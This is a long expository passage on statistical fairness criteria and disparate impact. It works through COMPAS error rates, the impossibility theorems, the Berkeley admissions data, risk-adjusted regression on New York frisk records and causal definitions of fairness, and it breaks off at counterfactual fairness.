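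Hardt and colleagues criticized statistical parity for two reasons. It allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and at random in another, as long as the lender approves the same percentage of each. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ, even though it would be hard to accuse a lender of discrimination for lending to exactly the people who would repay. Equalized odds allows perfect prediction even when base rates differ.

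They tried the criteria on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify for a loan than white people who would not default. Under statistical parity, white people who would not default found it harder. They calculated that a lender would keep 99.3% of the greatest possible profit with a single cutoff, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under statistical parity. Equalized odds was expensive because the scores predicted default better for white borrowers, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy.

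### Why the two sides could not both be satisfied

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the error rates and the predictive values in the COMPAS table constrain each other. Write *b* for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for its positive predictive value. In a group of *n* people there are

- *nb*(1 − FNR) true positives, and
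- *n*(1 − *b*)FPR false positives.

The PPV is the true positives' share of all positive predictions, so the number of false positives for each true positive is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second count above by the first gives the same ratio:

(1 − *b*)FPR / *b*(1 − FNR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The right-hand side is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants in Broward County and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. These are the false positive rates in the table.

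The identity holds for any classifier because it follows from the counts of the four cases. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, their false positive rates must be proportional to *b*/(1 − *b*), the odds of rearrest. In Broward County those odds are 1.06 and 0.65, so the group with the higher odds would have to have a false positive rate 1.6 times the other group's.

The exception is a PPV of 100%, which makes the middle factor zero, so neither group has any false positives. Such a classifier could still miss half the recidivists in each group. But among the people it labelled low risk, recidivists would then be more common in the group with the higher base rate, which violates the other half of predictive parity. The classifier avoids this only if it has no false negatives either. So when base rates differ, full predictive parity and equal error rates can both hold only if the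 predictions are all correct, or all wrong, in which case reversing them would make them all correct.

Closing the racial gap in COMPAS's error rates would therefore have widened the gap in its PPVs. If the program had made errors about Black defendants at the rates it made them about white defendants, 70% of the Black defendants it labelled higher risk would have been rearrested, against 59% of the white ones. Judges would then have had a reason to treat the same label differently by race. Chouldechova considered keeping the PPVs equal and matching only the false positive rates instead. The false negative rate for Black defendants would then have had to rise from 28% to about 70%, which would make the program nearly useless for them. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ.

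### The same conflict for scores

The identity concerns yes-or-no predictions, but COMPAS produces a score, and an analyst might hope to escape the conflict by not imposing a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not help. They considered scores that are meant as probabilities and set three conditions:

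1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome.
2. Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
3. Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The balance conditions are versions of equal error rates for scores. To see the conflict, let *u* be the average score of people without the outcome and *v* the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

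*b* = (1 − *b*)*u* + *bv*, which rearranges to (1 − *b*)*u* = *b*(1 − *v*).

If both balance conditions hold, *u* and *v* are the same in the two groups. But two different values of *b* can satisfy the equation with the same *u* and *v* only if *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, meaning that everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1. So all three conditions can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to scores produced by any method, including human judgment.

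Calibration compares people with the same score, while predictive parity compares everyone above a cutoff. A calibrated score can therefore fail predictive parity if one group has more people far above the cutoff. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, as Chouldechova confirmed, but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5.

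Stewart and colleagues have since proved that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). Legislators have still taken an interest in equal error rates. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required them of any program that scores defendants before trial, according to a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues.

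### Disparate impact as a difference in penalty

Disparate impact concerns what happens to people, so a program's false positive rate does not measure it directly. To connect the two, Chouldechova supposed that a judge gives every defendant labelled low risk a penalty of *t*_min and every defendant labelled higher risk a penalty of *t*_max. She then defined disparate impact as the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants with given outcomes.

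Consider people who do not reoffend. All of them receive at least *t*_min, and the false positives among them receive a further *t*_max − *t*_min. Their average penalty is therefore

*t*_min + (*t*_max − *t*_min) × FPR.

Subtracting the white average from the Black average removes the first term:

difference in penalty = (*t*_max − *t*_min) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

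Because the penalty depends only on the label, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is proportional to the gap in false positive rates. If the penalty is 2 months for a low-risk label and 12 months for a high-risk label, then at the Broward County rates Black defendants who would not reoffend serve on average 10 × 0.214, or about 2.1 months more than white defendants who would not. Among people who do reoffend, the difference is proportional to the gap in false negative rates and is about 2.0 months. If low-risk defendants go free, a Black defendant who would not reoffend is 1.9 times as likely to be locked up as a white one.

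The same calculation regardless of outcome gives (*t*_max − *t*_min) multiplied by the parity gap, or 2.4 months. So selection rates and error rates can both measure a difference in expected penalty, but for different sets of people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes a more general argument of this kind, deriving the conditions under which various parity measures, including equal false positive rates, are special cases of a criterion based on people's utility.

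Chouldechova checked whether more serious criminal records explained the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. She also applied sentence ranges based on Pennsylvania's guidelines to the Broward County defendants. Black defendants would have received longer average sentences for every class of charge except the most serious, where there were few cases. The same was true when the sentence rose gradually with the score.

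Her measure depends on how the score is used. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, and a false positive may then be an advantage. The measure compares two groups under one policy, so, like a gap in selection rates, it does not show the program's effect. It also does not estimate the effect of race on the score, which would require a causal graph.

### Equal error rates and the four-fifths rule

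A group's selection rate is a mixture of its true positives and its false positives. Writing TPR for the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR,

selection rate = TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*).

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, and subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates).

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR, in which case the prediction is unrelated to the outcome. The employer in the first confusion matrix satisfies equalized odds exactly, since it hires 80% of the good workers and 20% of the poor ones in both groups, yet it fails the four-fifths rule. The next table keeps its base rates of 50% and 30% and changes only the accuracy of its program:

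| TPR | FPR | Hired, group 1 | Hired, group 2 | Selection-rate ratio | Good workers among those hired, groups 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% and 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 | 80% and 63% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 34% | 0.68 | 90% and 79% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 100% and 100% |

Every row satisfies equalized odds. As the program's predictions improve, the selection-rate ratio falls, and only the program that picks at random passes the four-fifths rule. The gap in the last column also shrinks and disappears when prediction is perfect, as Chouldechova's identity requires. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends checking how much base rates differ before relying on statistical parity.

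In Broward County, COMPAS was a weak predictor, so the factor TPR − FPR was small, about 0.29 for white defendants. If the program had had the white error rates for both races, the 12-point difference in base rates would have produced a parity gap of 0.29 × 12, or about 3.5 points, instead of 24. The selection-rate ratio for a low-risk label would have been 0.95. Under equalized odds, then, the difference in base rates would produce very little of the actual gap in labels.

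### Different distributions of risk

COMPAS had roughly equal predictive values for Black and white defendants, but it exaggerated the difference between the groups. It labelled 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants higher risk, while 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that applying a single cutoff to groups with different risk distributions can be expected to produce this exaggeration, and that error rates are therefore a poor test of discrimination.

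Suppose every defendant has either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending, and a judge who knows each person's risk detains those with a 60% chance. These higher-risk defendants make up 75 of the 100 people in one group and 25 of the 100 in the other.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Detained | 75% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
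| False negative rate | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| Would reoffend, among those detained | 60% | 60% |

The judge treats equally risky people identically, yet the judge's error rates differ between groups by much more than those of COMPAS. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a judge applies a harsher standard to one group depends on how the judge treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the cutoff, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it.

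Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff, chosen by weighing the harm of detention against the crime it prevents. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cutoff is 25%. By their estimates for Broward County, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would then be to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (Their text gives these cutoffs for the opposite groups, but the rest of the passage makes sense only this way round.) Because they consider the criteria that conflict in the impossibility theorems flawed, they don't see the theorems as a great obstacle to fair decisions.

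They add that a false positive rate can improve for bad reasons. Suppose prosecutors begin to charge many Black people with minor drug offences, and judges release them all because they are unlikely to commit violence. If 1,000 such people joined the Black defendants in the COMPAS table and none was rearrested, the false positive rate would fall from 805/1,795 (45%) to 805/2,795 (29%), but nobody would be better off. This also weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that equalized odds encourages decision makers to collect better data on groups they predict badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants by discarding information. They pooled low-risk and high-risk people and gave them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random.

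The objection is sound against anyone who treats unequal error rates as proof of a double standard. It is weaker against Chouldechova, who is concerned with the penalty itself. In the example above, 60% of the harmless people in group 1 go to jail, compared with 14% in group 2, and being jailed harms them whether or not the judge used the same cutoff for both groups. Under disparate-impact law, such a result would call for a justification, and a well-founded single cutoff might provide one.

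A single cutoff is also only as fair as the estimates behind it. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that wants to avoid Black borrowers and so scores applicants by postcode alone. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank applies one cutoff to everyone, yet it rejects many creditworthy Black applicants who live in risky areas. Comparing rejection rates among Black and white applicants who would repay would probably reveal this where a calibration check would not, but the comparison alone could not distinguish this bank from one that had used all the information available.

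Which error matters most also depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention. For a medical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold, it recommends calibration.

### Biased outcomes

Selection rates have an advantage over error rates because they can be computed without knowing *Y*. ProPublica had records of arrests, which are an imperfect guide to offences. Chouldechova points out that, according to FBI figures at the time, the police had solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Some of the people counted as false positives in the COMPAS table may therefore have reoffended without being arrested.

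If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded error rates will be distorted, and the direction may be surprising. Take two groups of 100 in which 50 people reoffend. A program labels 40 of the 50 offenders and 10 of the 50 others higher risk in each group, so its true error rates are all 20%. Now suppose the police arrest 80% of the offenders in group 1 and 40% in group 2, whatever their label:

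| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 18 of 60, or 30% | 34 of 80, or 43% |
| Recorded false negative rate | 8 of 40, or 20% | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| Recorded positive predictive value | 32 of 50, or 64% | 16 of 50, or 32% |

The program appears to be harsher on group 2, the more lightly policed group, because more of its offenders are recorded as innocent. If the police in Broward County watched Black defendants more closely, the same mechanism would have made the recorded gap in false positive rates smaller than the true one. However, a program trained on arrests would also learn to give the heavily policed group higher scores. Predictive values can mislead too, since in the example with groups 1 and 2 they differ by a factor of two although the program is equally accurate for both groups.

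One remedy is to choose an outcome that is harder to distort. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes matches the mix that victims report, which is not true of drug arrests. For COMPAS's separate violent crime score, ProPublica found false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 38% and 63%. So the gap does not depend on minor offences, although it may still have arisen from different distributions of risk. The problem is smaller in lending because lenders directly observe whether borrowers default.

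Adjusting the data is less reliable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups' base rates were equal. The data then appeared to show parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from an audit study. In such studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group. Another difficulty is that a decision can alter the outcome, as when detention prevents a rearrest.

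### The same error rates from different causes

Error rates cannot show why a program treats two groups differently, even when the records of the outcome are perfect. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this by constructing two situations that produce identical data, in which 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay.

In the first situation, a lender has a measure of each applicant's financial conduct that is related to group only through repayment. The lender improves its predictions by adding points to the scores of the group that repays more often and subtracting them from the scores of the other group. In the second, the lender scores applicants by wealth alone. Wealth determines the chance of repayment, and one group is richer.

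With a cutoff of zero on the constructed scores, the lender approves 98% of those who would repay and 50% of those who would default in the richer or favoured group. In the other group, the figures are 50% and 2%. These rates are the same in both situations, as is every other statistic that depends only on group, score and outcome, even though the first lender profiles applicants by group and the second never looks at group membership. Recording the features as well would not help unless the analyst knew what they meant or made causal assumptions. Hardt and colleagues accordingly describe their criterion as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness", and say that a violation is a reason to investigate.

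## Should similarly qualified people be compared instead?

Equalized odds compares people by how they turned out, which a decision maker cannot know in advance. An alternative is to compare people who had the same qualifications at the time of the decision. A decision satisfies conditional statistical parity if people with the same value of some legitimate factor *L* have the same selection rate whatever their group:

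P(*D* = 1 | *L* = *l*, *A* = 1) = P(*D* = 1 | *L* = *l*, *A* = 2), for every value *l*.

The legitimate factor *L* might be years of experience, credit history, or several such things at once. Calling it legitimate means the analyst accepts it as a good reason for treating people differently. The result depends a great deal on the choice of *L*. With no factor at all, the condition is statistical parity. If *L* contains everything the decision maker considered, any rule that ignores group membership satisfies the condition, however much it disadvantages one group.

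### The Berkeley admissions data

For the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. The selection-rate ratio was 0.78. If the rates had been equal, Berkeley would have admitted 277 more women, a shortfall far too large to attribute to chance.

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), looked for the departments responsible, since departments made most of the decisions. Of the 85 they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of only 26 women. Another six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

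The figures for the six largest departments, which come from a statistics textbook and appear in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, show where the missing women went:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
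| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Departments A and B were easy to enter, and 51% of these men applied to them but only 7% of these women. Most of the women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. To remove the effect of this difference, one can weight each sex's admission rate in each department by that department's share of all 4,526 applicants. The adjusted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women. The 15-point gap in favour of men becomes a 4-point gap in favour of women, an instance of Simpson's paradox. The reversal is due entirely to department A, without which both adjusted rates are 33%.

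Bickel and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the whole campus. They multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who applied there and added up the results. This gave 1,433 expected admissions, but Berkeley had admitted 1,493 women. Chance would produce a surplus of 60 about 3 times in 1,000. In the previous four years, the differences had been small enough to be due to chance.

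Bickel and colleagues concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women applicants. This conclusion depends on their stated but untested assumption that the men and women applying to a department were equally qualified. If the 108 women who applied to department A were much stronger than the men, the department might not have favoured them by admitting 82%. Biases in different departments can also cancel out in the campus total. They imagined one department that admits 50 too few women and another that admits 50 too many, which together would show no bias. When they pooled five years of data for each department, they found two that had admitted significantly fewer women than expected.

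The adjustment also does not explain why women applied where they did. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, which fewer women had studied, and Bickel and colleagues thought that earlier schooling had steered women into crowded and poorly funded fields. Comparing applicants within a department is reasonable if the question is whether admissions committees treated them alike. It would be a mistake if the challenge were to how Berkeley divided its places among departments, because the adjustment would remove the disparity in dispute.

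### Adjusting for too little or too much

An analyst who leaves out a relevant qualification may report a disparity where there is none, or miss one that exists. Suppose two banks judge applicants partly by payment history, and each bank has 100 applicants from each group:

| | Approved, good history | Approved, poor history | Approved, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Bank, group 1 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78% |
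| North Bank, group 2 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 54% |
| South Bank, group 1 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 54% |
| South Bank, group 2 | 56 of 80 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 58% |

North Bank treats applicants with the same history identically, but an analyst without data on payment histories would find an unexplained gap of 24 points. South Bank approves members of group 2 much less often than members of group 1 with the same history, but group 2's histories are so much better that its overall approval rate is still higher, and the analyst would see nothing wrong. Both errors are examples of omitted-variable bias, which Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call "the rule rather than the exception", because no data set records everything relevant to a decision.

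A regression estimates how the chance of a decision varies with each factor while the others stay fixed. A kitchen-sink regression adjusts for every recorded factor, which hides disparate impact if some of those factors are unjustified. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this problem included-variable bias and used *Griggs* to explain it. An analyst who compared Black workers only with white workers of the same diploma status would have found little wrong at Duke Power, although the plaintiffs were challenging the diploma requirement.

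Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the same work, put the example into symbols. Let *e* be the share of colleagues who have less experience than a given employee. An employee with a diploma has a probability *e* of promotion, and an employee without one has no chance. Experience has the same distribution in both races. With the diploma rates from North Carolina's census, 34% and 12%, the probability of promotion for employees with experience *e* is

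- 0.34*e* for white employees, and
- 0.12*e* for Black employees.

The gap at each level of experience is 0.22*e*. Since *e* averages one half, the average gap is 11 percentage points, with the company promoting 17% of white employees and 6% of Black employees. If the analyst adjusts for diplomas as well as experience, the gap is zero at every level. This correctly shows that there was no disparate treatment, since the company did not treat Black employees worse than white employees with the same credentials, but it hides the disparate impact.

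Comparing similarly qualified people can also hide intentional discrimination. In the earlier example of a bank that used postcodes to avoid Black borrowers, a regression that adjusts for postcode would find no racial disparity. But postcode may also help predict the risk of a loan, so leaving it out can cause omitted-variable bias. Ayres proposed including doubtful factors but capping each one's weight in the regression. Jung and colleagues object that any particular cap is hard to defend.

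### Risk-adjusted regression

Their solution is to count each factor only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision maker legitimately cares about. They call the method risk-adjusted regression and apply it to police frisks, where the relevant outcome is finding a weapon. Here *D* = 1 means that an officer frisks someone, which is the unfavourable decision.

1. Estimate each person's risk *μ*, the probability that a frisk would find a weapon, from everything on record, including race and possible proxies for it.
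2. Compare how often officers frisk people of different races with the same estimated risk, adjusting for nothing else. The regression is log[P(*D* = 1)/P(*D* = 0)] = *θ* + *g*(*μ*), where *g* is a curve fitted to the data and *θ* takes a separate value for each race. It is zero for white people, so *e*^*θ* (with *e* now the mathematical constant) is another group's odds of being frisked relative to those of equally risky white people.
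3. Calculate how far the answer could change if the risk estimates are wrong because officers noticed things that they did not record.

In the promotion example, the relevant outcome is good work. If a diploma did not help to predict good work among people with equal experience, the method would give it no weight, and the 11-point gap would remain. If a diploma helped slightly, it would explain a small part of the gap.

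The method uses race to estimate risk because leaving out a protected attribute can distort the estimates. A model that ignored sex, for example, would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Because the method compares people at the same level of risk, it also avoids the problem of infra-marginality that affects error rates. The judge in the earlier example, who detained only people with a 60% risk, would show no disparity.

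The weak point is the first step. A frisk reveals whether a person has a weapon, but nobody learns what a frisk would have found on the people whom officers let go. The model therefore learns from frisked people and assumes that others with the same recorded features were equally likely to be armed. If officers frisk those who give suspicious answers, the model will overestimate the risk of the rest. (For bail decisions, researchers can sometimes exploit the nearly random assignment of cases to judges instead.)

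### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues used records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department (NYPD) between 2008 and 2011. The law allows an officer to stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and to frisk them by patting down their outer clothing if the officer believes they have a weapon. The records include the time and place, the suspected crime, the officer's reasons for the stop and whether the officer found a weapon. Jung and colleagues fitted the risk model to frisks from 2008 and 2009, then used it to estimate risk for the 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011.

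Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The disparity depends heavily on the adjustment:

| Adjusting for | Odds of a frisk relative to white people: Black | Hispanic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| All recorded features | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | about 2 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

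Adjusting for risk increases the disparity because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. The model estimated that 2.7% of them had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. The kitchen-sink regression reduces the disparity because it controls for whatever reasons officers recorded, including "furtive movements", which is correlated with race but predicts weapons poorly.

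Jung and colleagues tested risk-adjusted regression on simulated stops in which race had no direct influence on frisks. Black people's odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times those of equally risky white people, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, gave weight to features that did not predict risk. Risk-adjusted regression estimated this ratio almost exactly, while the kitchen-sink regression found almost no disparity.

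An earlier RAND study of the NYPD's stops in 2006, *Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?*, compared people in similar circumstances, not people of similar risk. It matched white and nonwhite pedestrians on more than 25 features, including suspected crime, time and place. Before matching, the frisk rates were 45% for Black and Hispanic suspects and 29% for white suspects. After matching, they were 33% for nonwhite pedestrians and 29% for white pedestrians. Jung and colleagues' results suggest caution about treating the smaller gap as a measure of disparate impact. Matching on suspected crime, for instance, removes any disparity that arises because officers frisk readily for crimes that have little connection with weapons.

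### How wrong could the risk estimates be?

To test their assumption about unrecorded information, Jung and colleagues supposed that officers had noticed some unrecorded feature that raised the odds of both a frisk and finding a weapon. They allowed it to multiply each by up to three, however common or rare it was in each racial group. Black and Hispanic people were still more likely to be frisked than equally risky white people. The limit of three was a judgment, but they had some evidence for it, because when they deleted 20 important variables from the simulated data, the range of estimates under this limit still contained the true disparity.

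The later version replaces these quantities with one, the average absolute difference between true and estimated risk. For a given average error, Jung and colleagues calculated the largest and smallest disparities that the true risks could produce while still matching the weapon rates among people whom officers frisked. They treated an average error of 0.7 percentage points, over 40% of the average risk, as severe. When they divided the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial mix of stops, the estimates were similar in each set but less robust to error than those for the whole city. In the precincts where nonwhite people made up at least 97% of stops, an error of 0.7 points could mean that the true disparity was reversed, or that it was about ten times as large as the estimate.

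Even a reliable risk estimate may not yield a single answer. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people at every level of risk. But they frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people at low risk, and Black people more often than Hispanic people at high risk, so which of the two groups fared worse depends on how an analyst averages over risk. Jung and colleagues know of no legal rule that settles this. They also found that officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. Frisking only people with a high estimated risk could find as many weapons with far fewer frisks, so a plaintiff might propose that policy as a less discriminatory alternative.

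Comparing similarly qualified people does not correct for people missing from the records. The NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023), by the official overseeing court-ordered reforms, found that frisk rates among recorded stops no longer differed significantly by race after the reforms began. With an adjustment for stops that officers had failed to document, however, Black people were between 8 and 14 percentage points more likely to be frisked than white people and others between 2016 and 2019.

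### Ability and test questions

Educational testers face a similar problem when one group answers a question correctly less often than another. They distinguish a real difference in ability between the groups, which they call impact, from differential item functioning, in which equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. (This use of "impact" is almost the reverse of the legal one, since it refers to the part of the gap that the question did not create.)

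Suppose high-ability students have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and low-ability students have a 40% chance. If 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 have high ability, the groups score 68% and 52%. Now suppose half of each group has high ability, but an unfamiliar word in the question lowers every group 2 student's chance by 16 percentage points. The groups then score 60% and 44%. The gap is 16 points in both cases, but only the question with the unfamiliar word needs rewriting.

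Comparing students of equal ability would distinguish the two cases. This comparison tests for conditional statistical parity, with ability as the legitimate factor. But testers cannot observe ability, so they commonly match students on total test score instead. If many questions put group 2 at the same disadvantage, its members' total scores will understate their ability. Matching on those scores then hides much of the disadvantage, as matching on diplomas would have done in *Griggs*.

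Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, quotes the American testing profession's 2014 standards, which state that it is often unclear whether a gap comes from real differences, from bias or from both. She argues that statistical comparisons can detect a disparity but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data. A causal graph can help if it is accurate, but someone must still justify accepting a difference that arises through ability.

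### Who decides what counts as a qualification?

A risk-adjusted regression requires fewer such judgments than an ordinary one, because the analyst has to defend the choice of outcome rather than each factor separately. For frisks, finding weapons is a relatively easy outcome to defend, since the law permits a frisk only for safety. But a police department might still argue that frisking low-risk people deters crime in dangerous neighbourhoods. Jung and colleagues adjusted for location to allow for this, but they warn that each such adjustment can bring back included-variable bias.

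Employment is harder because employers can have different goals. One might want workers who produce the most, and another might want workers who will stay for five years. If members of one group leave sooner because they live farther away, the second goal would justify a disparity that the first would not, even if the applicants and hiring decisions were identical. In causal terms, the legal defence of business necessity is a claim about which paths from group to decision are acceptable, and it requires the employer to argue for its goal. Hiring records can show how well a factor predicts whether workers will meet that goal, but not whether the employer is entitled to pursue it at one group's expense.

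## What would a causal definition compare?

A definition of disparate impact is causal if it compares what happened with what would have happened under some other condition. Three different things could change:

| Comparison | What changes | What may change as a result | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute comparison | The person's group | The decision | Would the employer have hired this applicant if she had belonged to another faith? |
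| Decision comparison | The decision | The person's later outcome | Would this rejected applicant have performed well if hired? |
| Practice comparison | The way the employer chooses | The gap between groups | Would the gap be smaller without the diploma requirement? |

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) sorted causal definitions of fairness into two families, one for the attribute comparison and one for the decision comparison. Their running example is college admissions. For the attribute comparison, an analyst can ask whether the college would have decided differently if an applicant's race had been different, since race may affect schooling and therefore test scores. For the decision comparison, let *Y*(1) be 1 if the applicant would earn a degree if admitted, and *Y*(0) be 1 if the applicant would earn one if rejected,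 perhaps from another college. Under one definition in this family, a fair college admits the same share of each group's applicants who would graduate if admitted (*Y*(1) = 1).

The practice comparison comes from American law, not from their taxonomy. Under that law, a plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The earlier diploma example was a practice comparison, with *D*(1) and *D*(0) as the decisions with and without the requirement. From here on, *D*(*a*) is the decision a person would receive if their protected attribute had the value *a*.

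### An invented employer

In this example, religion is again the protected attribute, with *A* = 1 for the advantaged faith and *A* = 0 for the disadvantaged one. Both faiths have the same number of applicants. *Z* is 1 for applicants who live near a training centre, and *W* is 1 for those who hold a certificate.

```
          Near centre (Z)
            /         \
           v           v
   Religion (A) ---> Certificate (W)
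            \         /
             v       v
             Hired (D)
```

Region influences religion in this example, and not the other way round, so a change of faith would not move anyone nearer to the centre. The numbers are:

- 60% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group live near the centre.
- The probability of holding a certificate is 0.3 + 0.2*A* + 0.3*Z*.
- The probability of being hired is 0.1 + 0.1*A* + 0.5*W*.

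The term 0.2*A* might reflect better schools run by the advantaged faith, and 0.1*A* an interviewer's preference for its members. In the advantaged group, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 68% of applicants hold a certificate, against 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 42% in the disadvantaged group. The employer therefore hires

- 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 54% of the advantaged group, and
- 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 31% of the disadvantaged group.

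The parity gap is 23 points, and the selection-rate ratio is 0.57.

### The average effect and the effect on one group

The average effect of the attribute is

P(*D*(1) = 1) − P(*D*(0) = 1).

The total effect, as many authors call it, is the hiring rate if everybody belonged to the advantaged group, minus the hiring rate if nobody did. It includes everything that follows from the change of group. Here, changing *A* from 0 to 1 directly adds 0.1 to an applicant's chance of being hired. It also adds 0.2 to the chance of having a certificate, which raises the chance of being hired by another 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The total effect is therefore 20 percentage points.

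The effect on members of the disadvantaged group is

P(*D*(1) = 1 | *A* = 0) − P(*D*(0) = 1 | *A* = 0).

This effect is the change in the disadvantaged group's hiring rate if its members had belonged to the advantaged group. The employer would have hired 51% of them instead of 31%, so the effect is also 20 points. Their rate would still have been 3 points below the advantaged group's 54%, because fewer of them live near the centre.

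The two effects are equal here only because changing *A* helps everybody by the same amount. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) constructs a case where they differ. An employer hires 5 of 12 women and 5 of 12 men, so there is no parity gap. The survey also gives the decision each applicant would have received as a member of the other sex, which no real data set contains. Only 4 of the women would have got jobs as men, so being women raised their hiring rate by 8 percentage points. But 7 of the men would have got jobs as women, so being women would have raised the men's rate by 17 points. The average effect over all 24 applicants is 12.5 points.

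As at Berkeley, most of the women applied where selection was harder, in this case for jobs with flexible hours. Eight of the 12 women did so, compared with 4 of the men. Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that an analyst should adjust for job type. But they attribute the women's choices to family reasons, and if those reasons depend on sex, job type is an intermediate variable.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. In the example, one of the rejected women would have been hired if she had been a man, and two of the women who were hired would have been rejected if they had been men.

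### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a condition that rules out effects of this kind for each sort of person, and not just on average. They wrote it for predictions. For decisions, it is

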